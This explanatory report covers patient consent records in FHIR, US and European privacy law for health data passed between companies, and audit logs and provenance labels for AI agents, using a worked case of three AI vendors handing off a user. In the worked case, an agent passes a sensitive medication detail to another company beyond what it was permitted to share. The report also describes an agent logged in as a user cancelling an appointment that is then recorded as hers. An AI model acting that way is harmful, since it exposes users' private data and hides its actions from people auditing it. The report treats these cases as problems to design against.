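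In HL7's example, the base decision is "deny", and one provision permits access by "Org A" from the start of 2020 to the end of 2022. That provision has three exceptions, which deny access for marketing, access to restricted data and access for payment. The payment exception does not apply to insurance claims, responses to claims, or accounts. When processing a payment, Org A can therefore see an ordinary claim but not a patient's test results.

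### What Release 5 leaves out and Release 6 would change

The Consent resource's largest omission is enforcement. It records what the patient decided, but HL7 expects separate access-control software to apply that decision, so a company could store a valid Consent and ignore it. The resource also doesn't specify what happens when a patient has made no choice. HL7 notes that every organisation needs a policy for this, which often allows sharing only for treatment.

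Release 5 also has no order of precedence for rules that conflict. Suppose Org A requests a restricted insurance claim to process a payment. One rule allows claims to be shared for payment, but another blocks restricted data. In the Release 6 draft of HL7's *Resource Consent*, the rule that comes first takes precedence. The rule on restricted data comes first in the example, so Org A would not get the claim, though it presumably would if the order were reversed. A patient choosing options on a screen is unlikely to realise that the order of the rules matters.

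HL7's *Data Access Policies*, another draft, describes an alternative that puts the rules in a separate resource called Permission. Whoever writes the rules can specify that any matching refusal overrides every permission. This seems safer for health details, because a mistake in the order of the rules could not release anything the patient had refused to share.

Among its smaller changes, the Release 6 draft requires a base decision whenever a Consent contains provisions and gives the patient's own rules priority over the general policy behind them. It also removes the option of writing a rule as a free-form expression.

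HL7 still lists Release 5 as the current version and expects at least one more vote on Release 6, according to its *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)*. Notes from a German workshop, gematik's *FHIR R6 Workshop im Juni* (2026), put the earliest release at the end of 2027 or early 2028. In September, a working group whose own standard depends on Release 6 expected earlier publication, in the first half of 2027, according to Health Samurai's *SQL on FHIR WG Meetings* (2026). Once voters approve the release, HL7 will not allow later versions to make breaking changes to it, so a poor rule on precedence would be hard to correct.

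Many developers will still encounter an older version. The German workshop noted that the European Health Data Space, the EU's framework for sharing health data, so far refers only to Release 4. That release stores the base decision in a different field and allows only one top-level provision.

### Security labels and partial sharing

Security labels make it possible to share only part of a record, which is called data segmentation. Confidentiality labels are ranked, so permission to see "very restricted" data includes "restricted" data, and a refusal to share "restricted" data also covers "very restricted" data. IHE's *Privacy Consent on FHIR (PCF)* (2024), a guide from an organisation that helps health systems apply such standards, allows labels in both the main rule and its exceptions, so a patient can share her record for treatment but exclude everything with a particular label.

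Reese and Day (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Trust*, illustrate the need for this with the story of Maria, a 62-year-old woman recovering at home after a hospital procedure. She wants her husband to see her medicines and care plan, but not the records of some sensitive care she had decades ago. The hospital can only share everything or nothing, so she chooses nothing. Her husband has to rely on what she can tell him, and her health insurer refuses to discuss her treatment with him. Reese and Day wrote the story to promote HL7's work on consent, but an all-or-nothing choice is a real obstacle for anyone who wants to keep part of their record private.

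Labels help only if they are attached correctly. Software can automatically label a prescription in a hospital record because it has its own entry, but in a chat the same medicine may appear halfway through a sentence about sleep. Vendor A would have to label individual statements, probably with an AI model, and each mistake would either expose private information or withhold useful information.

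### How organisations could find and revoke consents

Reese and Day point out that when a patient's data moves to another organisation, the authorization she gave at the first rarely goes with it. *Scalable Consent Management*, a guide from HL7's FHIR at Scale Taskforce (FAST), describes how to fix this. Each organisation manages the consents it collects, and other organisations can find and copy them without a central store.

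After a patient agrees, software files the consent with a server. Other organisations can search the server by patient, date, status, manager or controller, and subscribe to be notified of changes. If the patient revokes the consent, the server marks it as inactive but must not delete it. If she wants to change the details, HL7 recommends revoking the old consent and filing a new one instead of editing it, to preserve the history. A system must also log each decision it bases on a consent, including refusals. The log would let Maria see who had asked for her data and been refused.

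The guide supports simpler rules than FHIR itself. It uses Release 4, covers only privacy consents and allows a single level of exceptions. The people and organisations in a consent need identifiers that work in other systems, because one hospital's internal patient number is useless to another. Like Release 5, the guide leaves other software to decide on requests and enforce the decisions.

HL7 planned to publish the guide in June 2026. At the end of July, HL7 was still inviting developers to a webinar for a first look at it (*Building the Consent Trust Stack*, 2026). Neither that post nor Reese and Day's article reports how many organisations use the guide, so it is better to treat it as a detailed design than as a proven system.

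### Consent about AI

John Moehrke's *Consent about AI* (2026), a blog post from February, proposes two ways for patients to control how AI systems use their data.

The first method is to permit or deny a purpose. HL7's purpose-of-use codes already cover training a model (MLTRAINING), decision support in treatment (TREATDS) and decision support in payment (PMTDS). A patient could let an AI system advise her doctor but refuse to let anyone train a model on her records. Moehrke considers this the cleaner method because the rule doesn't depend on a particular product, so it stays valid when a hospital buys a new one.

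He cautions that the AI system, or the software that feeds it, must state its purpose truthfully, and adds that health care already relies on this kind of trust in many other settings. That is a fair point about hospitals, which share regulators and often contracts. But vendor B could request sleep data for treatment and later train a model on it, and vendor A would have no way to tell.

The second method is to name a specific AI system, which FHIR represents as a Device. This would suit a patient who trusts one product and no others. But it works only if the records attribute every access to that Device, which Moehrke warns may not happen, depending on how the AI system is built. He also calls the method fragile, because a new model or new software would be a new Device and need a new rule.

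Rules that name a system become outdated when the vendor upgrades it, so they are much safer when the base decision is "deny". If a patient has denied access to every system except model X, an upgrade to model Y shuts the vendor out until she agrees again. If she has permitted every system except model X, the upgrade lets model Y in without her knowledge.

Moehrke also describes permissions with limits, such as allowing training only on data without identifying details. He warns that a system should not release data under a limit unless it can trust the recipient to enforce it.

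### A consent record for the worked case

Suppose the woman tells vendor A that the sleep coach may see information about her sleep but not about her medicines. A simplified Consent, using the structure of Release 5, could look like this:

```
status        active
grantor       the woman
grantee       vendor B
manager       vendor A
controller    vendor A
decision      deny
provision     (permits)
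    actor       vendor B
    purpose     treatment
    period      the next 30 days
    code        sleep
    provision   (denies)
        security label   medication
```

Vendor A holds the data, so it checks B's requests against the record.

In the first request, B asks for the times when the woman went to bed and woke up this week, and gives treatment as the purpose. The base decision is "deny", but the first provision permits access because B is the named actor, the purpose and date are right, and the data is about sleep. The times have no medication label, so the inner provision does not apply and A releases them.

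In the second request, B asks A why she is seeking help. She had said, "I stopped my antidepressant and I can't sleep". Her answer also concerns sleep, so the first provision applies. But A has labelled the sentence as medication information, so the inner provision applies too, and A refuses.

The inner provision exists to handle sentences like this. A request for a plain list of medicines would fail without it, because the list is not sleep data. A request to train a model on her sleep data would also fail, as long as B stated its purpose honestly.

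### Withholding the fact that matters

Vendor A could still send only the harmless half of the sentence, "I can't sleep". That would follow the woman's instructions exactly but give B no more information than it had in the original case. Maria's care suffered because she could not choose more precisely what to share, but that precision also makes it easier to withhold a fact without knowing what depends on it. Applying the rules correctly cannot prevent this, because nothing in the record marks the antidepressant as essential for safe advice.

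In one of the consent patterns HL7 lists, the patient refuses to share data except for emergency treatment. Under that exception, the hospital could see that she had stopped the antidepressant, but only after the withdrawal reaction had sent her there.

Overriding her choice would be hard to justify, and it would lead users to tell A less. Instead, before she decides, A should explain that stopping an antidepressant can cause sleeplessness and that a coach who doesn't know about it may give the wrong advice. She might then agree to a vaguer statement, such as "a recent health change may be affecting her sleep". If she still refuses, A should not send her to B for this problem and should suggest that she talk to her prescriber or a pharmacist.

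### Gaps that reveal what they hide

If A answers the second request with "refused: medication", this reveals to B that the woman wants to hide a medicine. A full copy of the consent would reveal the same thing. HL7 acknowledges that other systems may need to see a consent to follow it, but that the consent itself can be private. Organisations therefore often exchange partial versions, and software should not assume that it may look up the original. HL7 also advises that consent servers show a consent only to the organisations involved in it, but that would not help here because this consent names B.

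Vendor A could send B only the part of a user's consent that permits access to sleep data. B might then assume that she takes no medicines and hasn't stopped taking any. The handoff form has a separate answer for a user who won't say, but that answer would reveal that she is withholding something.

It would be better to attach the same notice to every handoff: "This summary may leave out health information. Ask about medicines before giving advice." Because every summary would carry the notice, it would reveal nothing about her in particular. B would then ask her, and she could decide again whether to answer.

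### Revocation after the data has gone

Suppose the woman revokes her consent after three days. Vendor A marks it as inactive and refuses B's next request. Other systems that hold copies of the consent may keep relying on those copies until they are notified of the change, a delay that HL7 calls a "window of risk". The FAST guide recommends, but does not require, that these systems subscribe to updates. A system that cannot subscribe should fetch a fresh copy before each decision.

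None of this recovers the three days of sleep data that B already has. In HL7's description of a revocation, the consent becomes inactive, the system records the event, and it keeps the signed form if the law required one. The description does not include deleting data already sent. Data-protection law may require B to delete the sleep data, but the consent record alone does not.

Vendor A can limit the problem by sending less data at the start. If B had to request each week's sleep data when it needed it, and the user revoked consent after three days, B would have at most one week's data. But the coaching would stop working whenever A's system was unavailable.

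### Passing the data on to the booking agent

The consent names only vendor B, so A would refuse a request from vendor C. But B has its own copy of the sleep data and could send it to C without asking A. The FAST guide allows a copy of the consent to travel between systems, but each copy must still identify the system that created it. If B checked its copy before contacting C, it would see that C was not a permitted actor. Reese and Day also mention permissions that explicitly forbid the recipient to pass data on. Both safeguards depend on B's cooperation, the weakness Moehrke identified in limits generally.

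Vendor C still needs some information, so the woman could add a second provision that lets C see her contact details, the type of appointment and the latest acceptable date, for booking only. Release 4 allows only one top-level provision, so this would probably need a separate Consent there. B should ask her for this permission when it suggests an appointment, because at the first handoff she doesn't know that C will be involved.

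### What consumer chatbots would need

Consumer chatbots would first need a common format for consent, which neither MCP nor A2A provides. An A2A extension could carry a short record listing who may receive which data, for what purpose, until when, whether they may pass it on, and where to check that the consent is still valid. The rules need not be new. FHIR's Consent can already refer to policies in general-purpose languages such as ODRL, which vendors could use without adopting the rest of FHIR.

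They would also need shared identifiers and vocabulary. Vendor A identifies the woman by her account with A, which B cannot match to its own records. Codes such as "treatment" and "payment" assume a health service, and it is unclear whether a sleep coach's advice counts as treatment. If A and B disagree, the consent above could permit more than she intended. The vendors should also share a default for users who have made no choice, and for health details it should be "deny".

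Australia's Consumer Data Right, which lets people share data such as bank records between companies, is a useful model for handling withdrawn consent. According to CDR Support, when a customer withdraws consent through the company that holds her data, that company notifies the recipient at an address the recipient maintains for such notices. The company holding the data must then stop accepting the recipient's access token, the digital key used to request data, even if the token is still active.

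A tap on "Allow" may not be legally sufficient. HL7 treats a Consent as the binding record only if it meets local requirements, which can include a signature. Any other version must be identified as derived from the binding one. A chatbot vendor would therefore need to know what counts as valid consent wherever its users live.

Someone other than the vendors should also check that the vendors follow the rules. An app store owner, for example, could create test users who share their sleep data but not their medicines, hand these users from one service to the next, and look at what data each service received.

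## Who answers for personal data after it crosses to another company

Vendor A can use a consent record to limit what it sends to vendor B, but the record cannot protect the copy that B then holds. In the United States, the rules for that copy depend mainly on what kind of organisation B is. In the EU and the UK, they depend on who decides why and how B uses the data.

### Where HIPAA stops

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main American law on medical privacy, applies to health insurers, most health care providers and the clearinghouses that process their claims. It also applies to their business associates, the companies that handle patient data for them under contract. Other companies do not have to follow it, however sensitive their data is.

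A patient can request her records and give them to an app. HIPAA still protects the doctor's copy, but it does not cover the app's copy unless the app's vendor works for a provider or insurer. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told The Record that if the app is ChatGPT, OpenAI is bound only by its own promises, and that those terms can change at any time.

OpenAI has changed the privacy terms of ChatGPT Health. In its January announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), it promised not to train its models on conversations in the health section and to keep health memories out of other chats. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that American users began to get a revised version in July. Under the *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November, OpenAI still does not train on records synced from a doctor or from Apple Health. But depending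 on the user's settings, it may improve its models using conversations that refer to those records, such as a chat in which ChatGPT explains a blood test result. These conversations can also create memories that personalise later chats.

OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* told users that HIPAA does not apply to the product. According to JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI*, this is because OpenAI is neither an organisation HIPAA covers nor a business associate of one.

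### What applies outside HIPAA

The US has no general privacy law, as Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. It also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, whose current version took effect in July 2024. The rule covers apps that can draw health information from several sources, such as a sleep app that combines a user's answers with data from her watch. If the app's vendor loses her data or shares it without her permission, it must tell her within 60 days and report the breach to the FTC.

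Moen (2026), in *ai therapy apps and your privacy*, points to FTC orders against the health companies GoodRx, BetterHelp and Cerebral. The FTC accused all three of passing users' health information to advertising platforms. Its orders required GoodRx and BetterHelp to tell the recipients to delete the data, but the recipients were not parties to those orders.

Some states go further. Under Washington's My Health My Data Act, a company needs consent to share a person's health data unless the sharing is necessary for something she asked for. If she asks the company to delete her data, it must pass her request to every company it shared the data with, and those companies must delete it too. She can also sue. Nevada has a similar law but leaves enforcement to the state.

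Addiction treatment records have their own federal rules, 42 CFR Part 2, which generally require federally supported treatment programmes to get a patient's written consent before disclosing anything that identifies her as a patient. A revised version, mandatory since February 2026, lets one consent cover all future treatment, payment and health care operations. A hospital or insurer that receives records under such a consent may usually pass them on as HIPAA allows, but nobody may use them against the patient in legal proceedings without her specific consent or a court order.

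When a programme discloses records with consent, it must attach a notice of the restrictions and either a copy of the consent or a clear explanation of what it covers. An app that receives the records this way cannot freely pass them on. But if the patient downloads her file and uploads it to a chatbot herself, the limits on passing it on probably no longer apply. They also do not cover what she types into a chat about her addiction.

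### Controllers and processors in Europe and the UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it apply to consumer apps as well as hospitals. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Two vendors can therefore be related in three ways:

| Relationship | When it applies | Where the user takes a request | Who answers for a breach of the rules |
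|---|---|---|---|
| Separate controllers | Each uses the data for its own purposes | To each company, for its own copy | Each company, for its own use |
| Joint controllers | They decide the purposes and means together | To either company, whatever they agreed between themselves | Either may owe her the whole loss if both were at fault |
| Controller and processor | One uses the data only on the other's instructions | To the controller, which the processor must help | The controller, and also the processor if it ignored instructions or broke its own duties |

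Two companies can be joint controllers for one step and separate controllers for the next. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop whose website included Facebook's "Like" button. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they did not click it. The court held that the shop could be a joint controller for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By the same reasoning, vendor A could share responsibility for the transfer to B without answering for how B coaches the woman.

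AI agents make the roles harder to assign because an agent may choose its tools and services during a task. Agents often rely on several at once, which creates layered chains of processing, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists the problem among the new risks in its January 2026 report on agentic AI. It also lists the risk that companies define an agent's purpose too broadly, to leave room for open-ended tasks. If vendor A told users only that it used their data "to assist you", for example, it would be hard to say whether that included sending their health details to a sleep coach.

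The ICO says organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. It also found that an agent's design, including which data and tools it can reach, affects how the law applies. But Inside Privacy notes that the ICO's report sets out early thinking and is not formal guidance, so vendors still have to work out their roles from the general rules.

### How a contract can move the line

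Microsoft's use of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in its Copilot assistant shows how a contract can change who answers for the same data. This is a supplier relationship, not a handoff between two systems, but the public terms make each change in responsibility easy to follow.

Microsoft first offered Claude in Copilot in September 2025. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025) quotes a warning in Microsoft's documentation from the time that customers were choosing to share their data with Anthropic. Anthropic's terms applied in place of Microsoft's data protection agreement and its commitments on audits and storage location.

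On 7 January 2026, Anthropic became a subprocessor for Microsoft, meaning a processor that works for another processor. Microsoft withdrew the earlier option, under which customers accepted Anthropic's terms, extended its own data protection agreement to Claude and became responsible for overseeing Anthropic. Under the GDPR, a processor in Microsoft's position answers to its customer if its subprocessor fails to protect the data. Customers in Europe and the UK who had accepted Anthropic's terms had to opt in again.

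By June, responsibility for personal data had shifted back to Anthropic for some models. Anthropic keeps prompts to and replies from its most capable models for 30 days for trust and safety purposes, according to Topedia Blog's *New Microsoft 365 Admin setting to control AI Models in Preview*. Microsoft described Anthropic as an independent data processor working under its own terms for these models, which included Claude Fable 5, and told customers that Anthropic controlled how it stored and processed the data. The models were off by default.

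The companies cannot settle their roles completely by contract, though. Under the GDPR, a processor that decides for itself why it uses the data counts as a controller for that use. Anthropic keeps the prompts for its own safety work, so a regulator could conclude that it is a controller for that use, regardless of its role in the contract.

Where personal data is processed and who is responsible for it can change separately. After Anthropic became a subprocessor, data still went from Microsoft's cloud to servers that Anthropic used, mainly in the United States (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). In November, Lamanna (2026) announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Microsoft plans to process the data within the EU and neighbouring countries by the end of 2026. The models were then still off by default in those countries. Nine days later, Topedia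 Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would turn them on by default from 9 December unless an administrator had disabled them.

Contracts matter in the United States too. OpenAI does not sign business associate agreements for its consumer health features, but it offers them to hospitals and insurers that use ChatGPT for Healthcare. HIPAA can therefore protect a lab result in ChatGPT for Healthcare but not the same result in the consumer features.

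### When the conditions do not travel with the data

Even if the companies have settled their roles, a user's data may reach the other company's system without the permissions and duties attached to it, such as a customer's consent or a promise of confidentiality. Reid and colleagues call this a "data obligation failure". The sender cannot undo the transfer or control what the receiver's agent does next.

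Suppose vendor B has agreed to use the woman's medical details only for sleep coaching. B's agent keeps all her information in one working memory, and when it asks vendor C for an appointment, it includes "recently stopped an antidepressant" as helpful context. C stores this as an ordinary booking note. Nobody attacked either system, and C has no way to know that B should not have sent the detail.

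Reid and colleagues list four controls that a company can apply by itself. It can:

- keep a separate context for each outside agent or task
- filter outgoing messages for data that it may not share
- give its agent placeholders instead of real data, as suggested earlier for the booking message
- test for leaks over conversations as long as those it expects in use, including with testers who try to extract data.

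Separate contexts would probably help most in this example, because B's booking agent could not reveal a fact it never had. A filter for names and dates of birth could easily miss a remark about tablets. Placeholders work well for a field such as a phone number, but they offer little protection if the agent can write free text.

Placeholders can also change how the law applies. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held that data with a code in place of a name may not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the person. The company that collected the data must still tell the person who the recipient is. The ruling would be useful for research data but not for a booking, since the clinic needs to know who is coming.

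Reid and colleagues also recommend that the companies jointly map the data that passes between them and agree in advance how to respond to a leak. The three vendors have no agreement under which they could do either. A simpler safeguard would be to copy the notice from the addiction-treatment rules and attach the conditions to each message, ideally in a form that software can apply.

### Both legal systems applied to the worked case

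Suppose the woman let A tell B about the antidepressant, B's agent passed the detail to C by mistake, and C then leaked it.

**In the United States**, HIPAA never covered what she typed into A's chat. It would cover C only if C handled bookings on behalf of the clinic rather than B, because C would then be the clinic's business associate.

No general federal law requires A to ask her before it shares the detail, although breaking its privacy policy by sharing it could be deceptive. In Washington, A would usually need her consent. If the breach notification rule covers B's sleep coach, B must tell her that it sent the detail to C without her permission, and this duty applies even before the leak. If C is B's service provider, C must report the leak to B, which must then tell her.

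Her right to have the data deleted depends on her state. In Washington she could ask B to delete it, and B would have to notify C. Elsewhere she may have to rely on each company's own policy. According to OpenAI's earlier help page, for example, disconnecting medical records deleted them from b.well, the company that supplies the connection to health care providers, but information that had already appeared in the user's chats or memories stayed there until she deleted it herself.

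The FTC could pursue B for sharing the detail and C for poor security. The woman could sue under Washington's law, but in many other states she would need another legal basis.

**In the EU or the UK**, A and B are probably separate controllers, though they may be jointly responsible for the transfer. A would normally need her explicit consent to send health details, and it must tell her who receives them. B must explain how it will use the data no later than its first message to her.

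C is a processor if it only makes bookings on B's instructions. The GDPR requires a written contract for this, and B and C do not have one, so B would have broken the rules before anything leaked. If C also used her details for its own purposes, such as recommending clinics to her later, it would be a controller for that use.

She can ask A and B to delete her data. A company that deletes it must also tell everyone it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. After the leak, C must alert B without undue delay. B must then report the leak to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put her at risk. If the risk is high, B must also tell her directly.

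She could claim compensation from B for the leak. To avoid paying, B would have to prove that it was not in any way responsible, which would be difficult because it sent C a detail that C did not need. If C was also at fault, she could claim the whole loss from either company, and the one that paid could then claim a contribution from the other. A would probably owe her nothing if it sent the detail with her consent and had no reason to distrust B. Compensation for her withdrawal reaction is a separate matter.

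Overall, the European rules give her a clearer route. She doesn't need to know whether a sleep coach counts as health care, and she can start with B even if she has never heard of C. Washington's deletion rule is stricter in one respect, because C would have to act on the request rather than just be notified of it.

### Whether privacy law obstructs safe handoffs

Privacy law does not explain the omission in the original case, though vendors could argue that these rules discourage them from sharing the facts that keep users safe. Vendor A could have asked the woman whether it might tell the sleep coach that she had stopped an antidepressant. Data minimisation, which the DRCF describes as using only the data necessary for a specific purpose, would not have prevented this, because safe advice about her sleep depended on that fact.

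The laws also make exceptions for emergencies. HIPAA lets a doctor share records for treatment without the patient's written permission, and lets her warn others of a serious and imminent threat. The addiction-treatment rules allow disclosure to medical staff in a genuine emergency when nobody can get the patient's consent in time. The GDPR allows a company to use health data to protect someone's life if that person is physically or legally unable to consent. OpenAI's health notice allows the company to disclose data to protect the safety of its users or the public.

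The argument is stronger when a user can consent but refuses. If she tells a chatbot that she is thinking of suicide and does not want anyone else to know, the GDPR's emergency exception does not clearly apply. British law has another exception for safeguarding children and adults at risk, which can apply when asking for consent would undermine the protection. But an adult qualifies only if she has care needs and cannot protect herself, and a vendor can hardly judge either from a chat.

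Utah's law on mental health chatbots is a clearer example of a law that obstructs handoffs. It bars vendors from sharing a user's health information with third parties, with few exceptions. One lets a health care provider request the information with the user's consent, and another covers contractors that help the chatbot function. A handoff to another company's AI coach appears to fit neither, even if the user asks for it. If vendor B's coach counted as a mental health chatbot, B could give a user the name of a better service but could not tell that service why she needed it. An exception for handoffs that the user requests, limited to the facts the receiver needs, would fix this without allowing vendors to share her data more widely.

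## Records that show which system did what

After the woman in the worked case was hospitalized, an investigator might be unable to use the three vendors' logs to trace how information about the antidepressant was lost. Even if each vendor had logged everything its own system did, nothing links one company's entries to another's.

### Why complete logs may not fit together

Accurate logs from three vendors may not be enough to prove that their entries concern the same person. Suppose vendor A's log shows that conversation 8841 went to vendor B at 21:05 with a summary attached. B's log shows a new user signing up with an email address at 21:07, but dozens of other people arrived from A in the same few minutes, and the two companies' clocks differ slightly. Vendor C's log contains a booking request under an order number that appears in neither of the other logs.

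Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for cases where agents from different organisations interact and nobody can join their records. Incident investigations, audits and root-cause analysis all depend on joined records, so a broken chain also makes other failures between agents harder to fix.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she cannot cancel. She wants a refund but cannot tell which of the three agents made the mistake. In the Sydney booking described earlier, one company ran both agents and could compare their logs.

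A company may not know whose logs to ask for. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) introduced the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see. Vendor A knows about B because it sent the woman there, but A and C are beyond each other's horizons.

Later work on AI agents describes much the same limit, which Reid and colleagues call "cross-organisational opacity". Because an agent may choose services during a task, a record made at each handoff can show who was involved, which a list of suppliers cannot do.

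### Identity, signatures and a common log

Reid and colleagues propose that each organisation keep its own part of the log in a form that lets an investigator join the parts. This requires a shared identity system, signed records and a common log that nobody can secretly alter.

The identity system links every agent to a person or organisation that its counterparties can verify. Without it, the joined records could lead to an agent that belongs to none of the participants. For example, if B's log showed a summary from "assistant-7", B would need a way to confirm that A operated it.

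Each participant then signs the records of its own agents' actions. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If A signs the entry "sent summary to B at 21:05", A cannot later deny making it, and nobody else can change it unnoticed.

The common log protects the sequence of entries. In a typical design, each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, a short code computed from that entry's contents. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next one. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, discusses a trusted log within a single organisation. Reid and colleagues, who found the idea there, argue that it would also work between organisations.

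As Reid and colleagues explain, a signature shows only that the participant committed itself to the record's accuracy, not that the recorded action happened. A could sign a false entry stating that it had told B about the antidepressant, and the signature would still be valid. A signature also cannot reveal an event that A never recorded. The most useful evidence is therefore a pair of entries that two companies make separately about the same message, especially since A and B would have opposing interests after an accident.

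For a similar reason, Kühlewind and Birkholz would keep the record store separate from the agent whose actions it documents. They also describe a simpler arrangement, in which each agent runs its own store and sends its records to the other agent's store over their existing connection. This requires more trust in the companies. But A and B have no common platform, and if each held a signed copy of the other's record, they could at least settle what A sent and what B received.

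### Tracing and identity standards for agents

Engineers already use tracing to join logs within a company. Each request gets a random number when it enters the system, and every program that handles the request copies the number into its log and passes it on. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for these traces. According to Srinivasan, its conventions for AI agents standardise how software records actions, tool calls and decision points. A could pass its trace number to B, but the trace would end at B if B did not pass the number on to C.

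Kühlewind and Birkholz would extend an ordinary trace to show who is acting, on whose behalf, and with what authority at that moment. The user's side would record what she asked for and approved, the agent its actions and delegations, and the outside service the result. Because authority can change during a task, the records would also show each change. If the woman withdrew her consent on the third day, an investigator could check whether B's last request for data came before or after.

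This design is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has no official standing and expires in March 2027. The IETF has been cautious about the subject. It declined an initial request for a session, which Kühlewind (2026) made in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, in July. A session did take place at a later meeting in San Francisco, according to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

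Joined logs are of little use if they attribute actions to the wrong actor. Many people let an agent log in with their password, and the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warns that the agent's actions then look the same as the person's in an audit log. If B's coach logged in to the woman's calendar as her and cancelled a doctor's appointment, the calendar's log would show that she had cancelled it.

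*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards agency NIST, recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. This is harder for consumer agents, because the companies they contact have little control over how the agents identify themselves and may mistake them for people. In health care, *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT* recommends logs that tie each AI request to a specific user, agent and organisation.

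The identifier also has to be specific. Flanagan reports that engineers in San Francisco discussed the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. An investigator would need to know whether B's sleep coach had given part of the work to another agent, and which version of the coach talked to the woman, since an upgrade could make it quite different.

NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In a concept paper the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) was still asking industry basic questions, such as how to identify an agent and what information its identity should include. NIST drew on the replies for an August post, which also announced plans for an online hub and formal publications. In October, Booth (2026) set out design principles in *Design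 Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. This work has progressed steadily but has not yet produced a finished standard for vendors to adopt.

A standard might not be enough. Reid and colleagues warn that large vendors could adopt different standards or implement the same one differently, and that no institution has clearly taken on the job of making the vendors' identity systems work together.

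### How FHIR marks data that AI has influenced

If the clinic's record for the woman contained the entry "poor sleep, no medicines", her doctor would want to know whether a colleague or a chatbot had written it. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a guide to recording this.

Its basic tool is a security label with the code AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". Every FHIR resource that AI has influenced must carry the label, even if the AI wrote only one field. A further label can mark the field itself. The label does not show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician checked the result.

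A provenance record can identify the AI system, the time, the prompt, the other data the AI received, the output and any person who reviewed it. In FHIR, the AI system appears as a Device with a manufacturer, model number and version, and can link to a model card, which describes how the model was built and trained. An AI system can therefore be recorded as the author of a summary, although FHIR Release 5 no longer allows a device to own a Task.

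In the worked case, a provenance record for A's summary would help show where the sentence about the antidepressant was lost. If the sentence was in the input but not in the output, the error happened when A's system wrote the summary. If it was also missing from the input, the next step would be to check the system that selected the input.

Provenance records are optional, so a missing one does not mean that no AI was involved. The labels also depend on honest reporting, because HL7 treats them as declarations by the system that produced the data, and the guide offers no way to detect undeclared AI.

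A larger gap is that the guide does not cover several AI systems working in sequence. In Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026), John Moehrke, who worked on the guide, acknowledged this and planned to add a note that such chains were out of scope. In a July draft, HL7 had listed calls between agents among the things to record, but described these workflows as complex to capture.

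HL7 has put the guide to a ballot and revised it since, most importantly by making the label mandatory. The current text is a working build of version 1.0.0, intended for trial use, and is not an authorised HL7 publication.

The guide is already in use on a small scale. At the August walkthrough, the developer Malte Sussdorff described software running in two German practices with about ten doctors. It turns speech into text, replaces identifying details and has a language model suggest entries for the medical record. A doctor approves the entries, and the software saves them with a provenance record. Sussdorff was also building a display that marks these entries as "AI assisted" and shows the details when a doctor clicks. The software saves the transcript separately, with its own provenance record, to handle the sequence of AI steps.

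Vendors A, B and C could copy that last idea by each attaching a provenance record to its own output. But the German software is a single product, so its developers did not have to persuade another company to keep records.

In the United States, developers of medical AI are about to lose one reason to write model cards. Since January 2025, certified health record software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including who built it and its known risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). A federal rule from October 2026 drops this requirement, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The requirement was unlikely to cover a consumer sleep coach even before the change.

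### Log entries for the worked case

The table below shows a version of the worked case in which the clinic never answered C. All the entries have the same random handoff number.

| Time | Recorded by | Entry | What it helps settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 21:02 | A | User wrote: "I stopped my antidepressant and I can't sleep" | What A knew |
| Mon 21:05 | A | Sent to B: "User has trouble sleeping" (fingerprint 7c1e) | What A sent |
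| Mon 21:05 | B | Received from A: "User has trouble sleeping" (fingerprint 7c1e) | What B received |
| Mon 21:06 | B | Accepted the user for sleep coaching | When B became responsible for her |
| Mon 21:10 | B | Asked her about caffeine, bedtime and screens | Whether B asked about medicines |
| Thu 10:15 | B | Asked C to book an appointment and confirm by Fri 10:15 | What B wanted from C |
| Thu 10:15 | C | Received B's request | Whether the request arrived |
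| Thu 10:17 | C | Asked the clinic for a time | Whether C tried to book |
| Fri 10:15 | B | No confirmation from C; alerted staff, who did not open the alert | Whether C confirmed, and what B did next |

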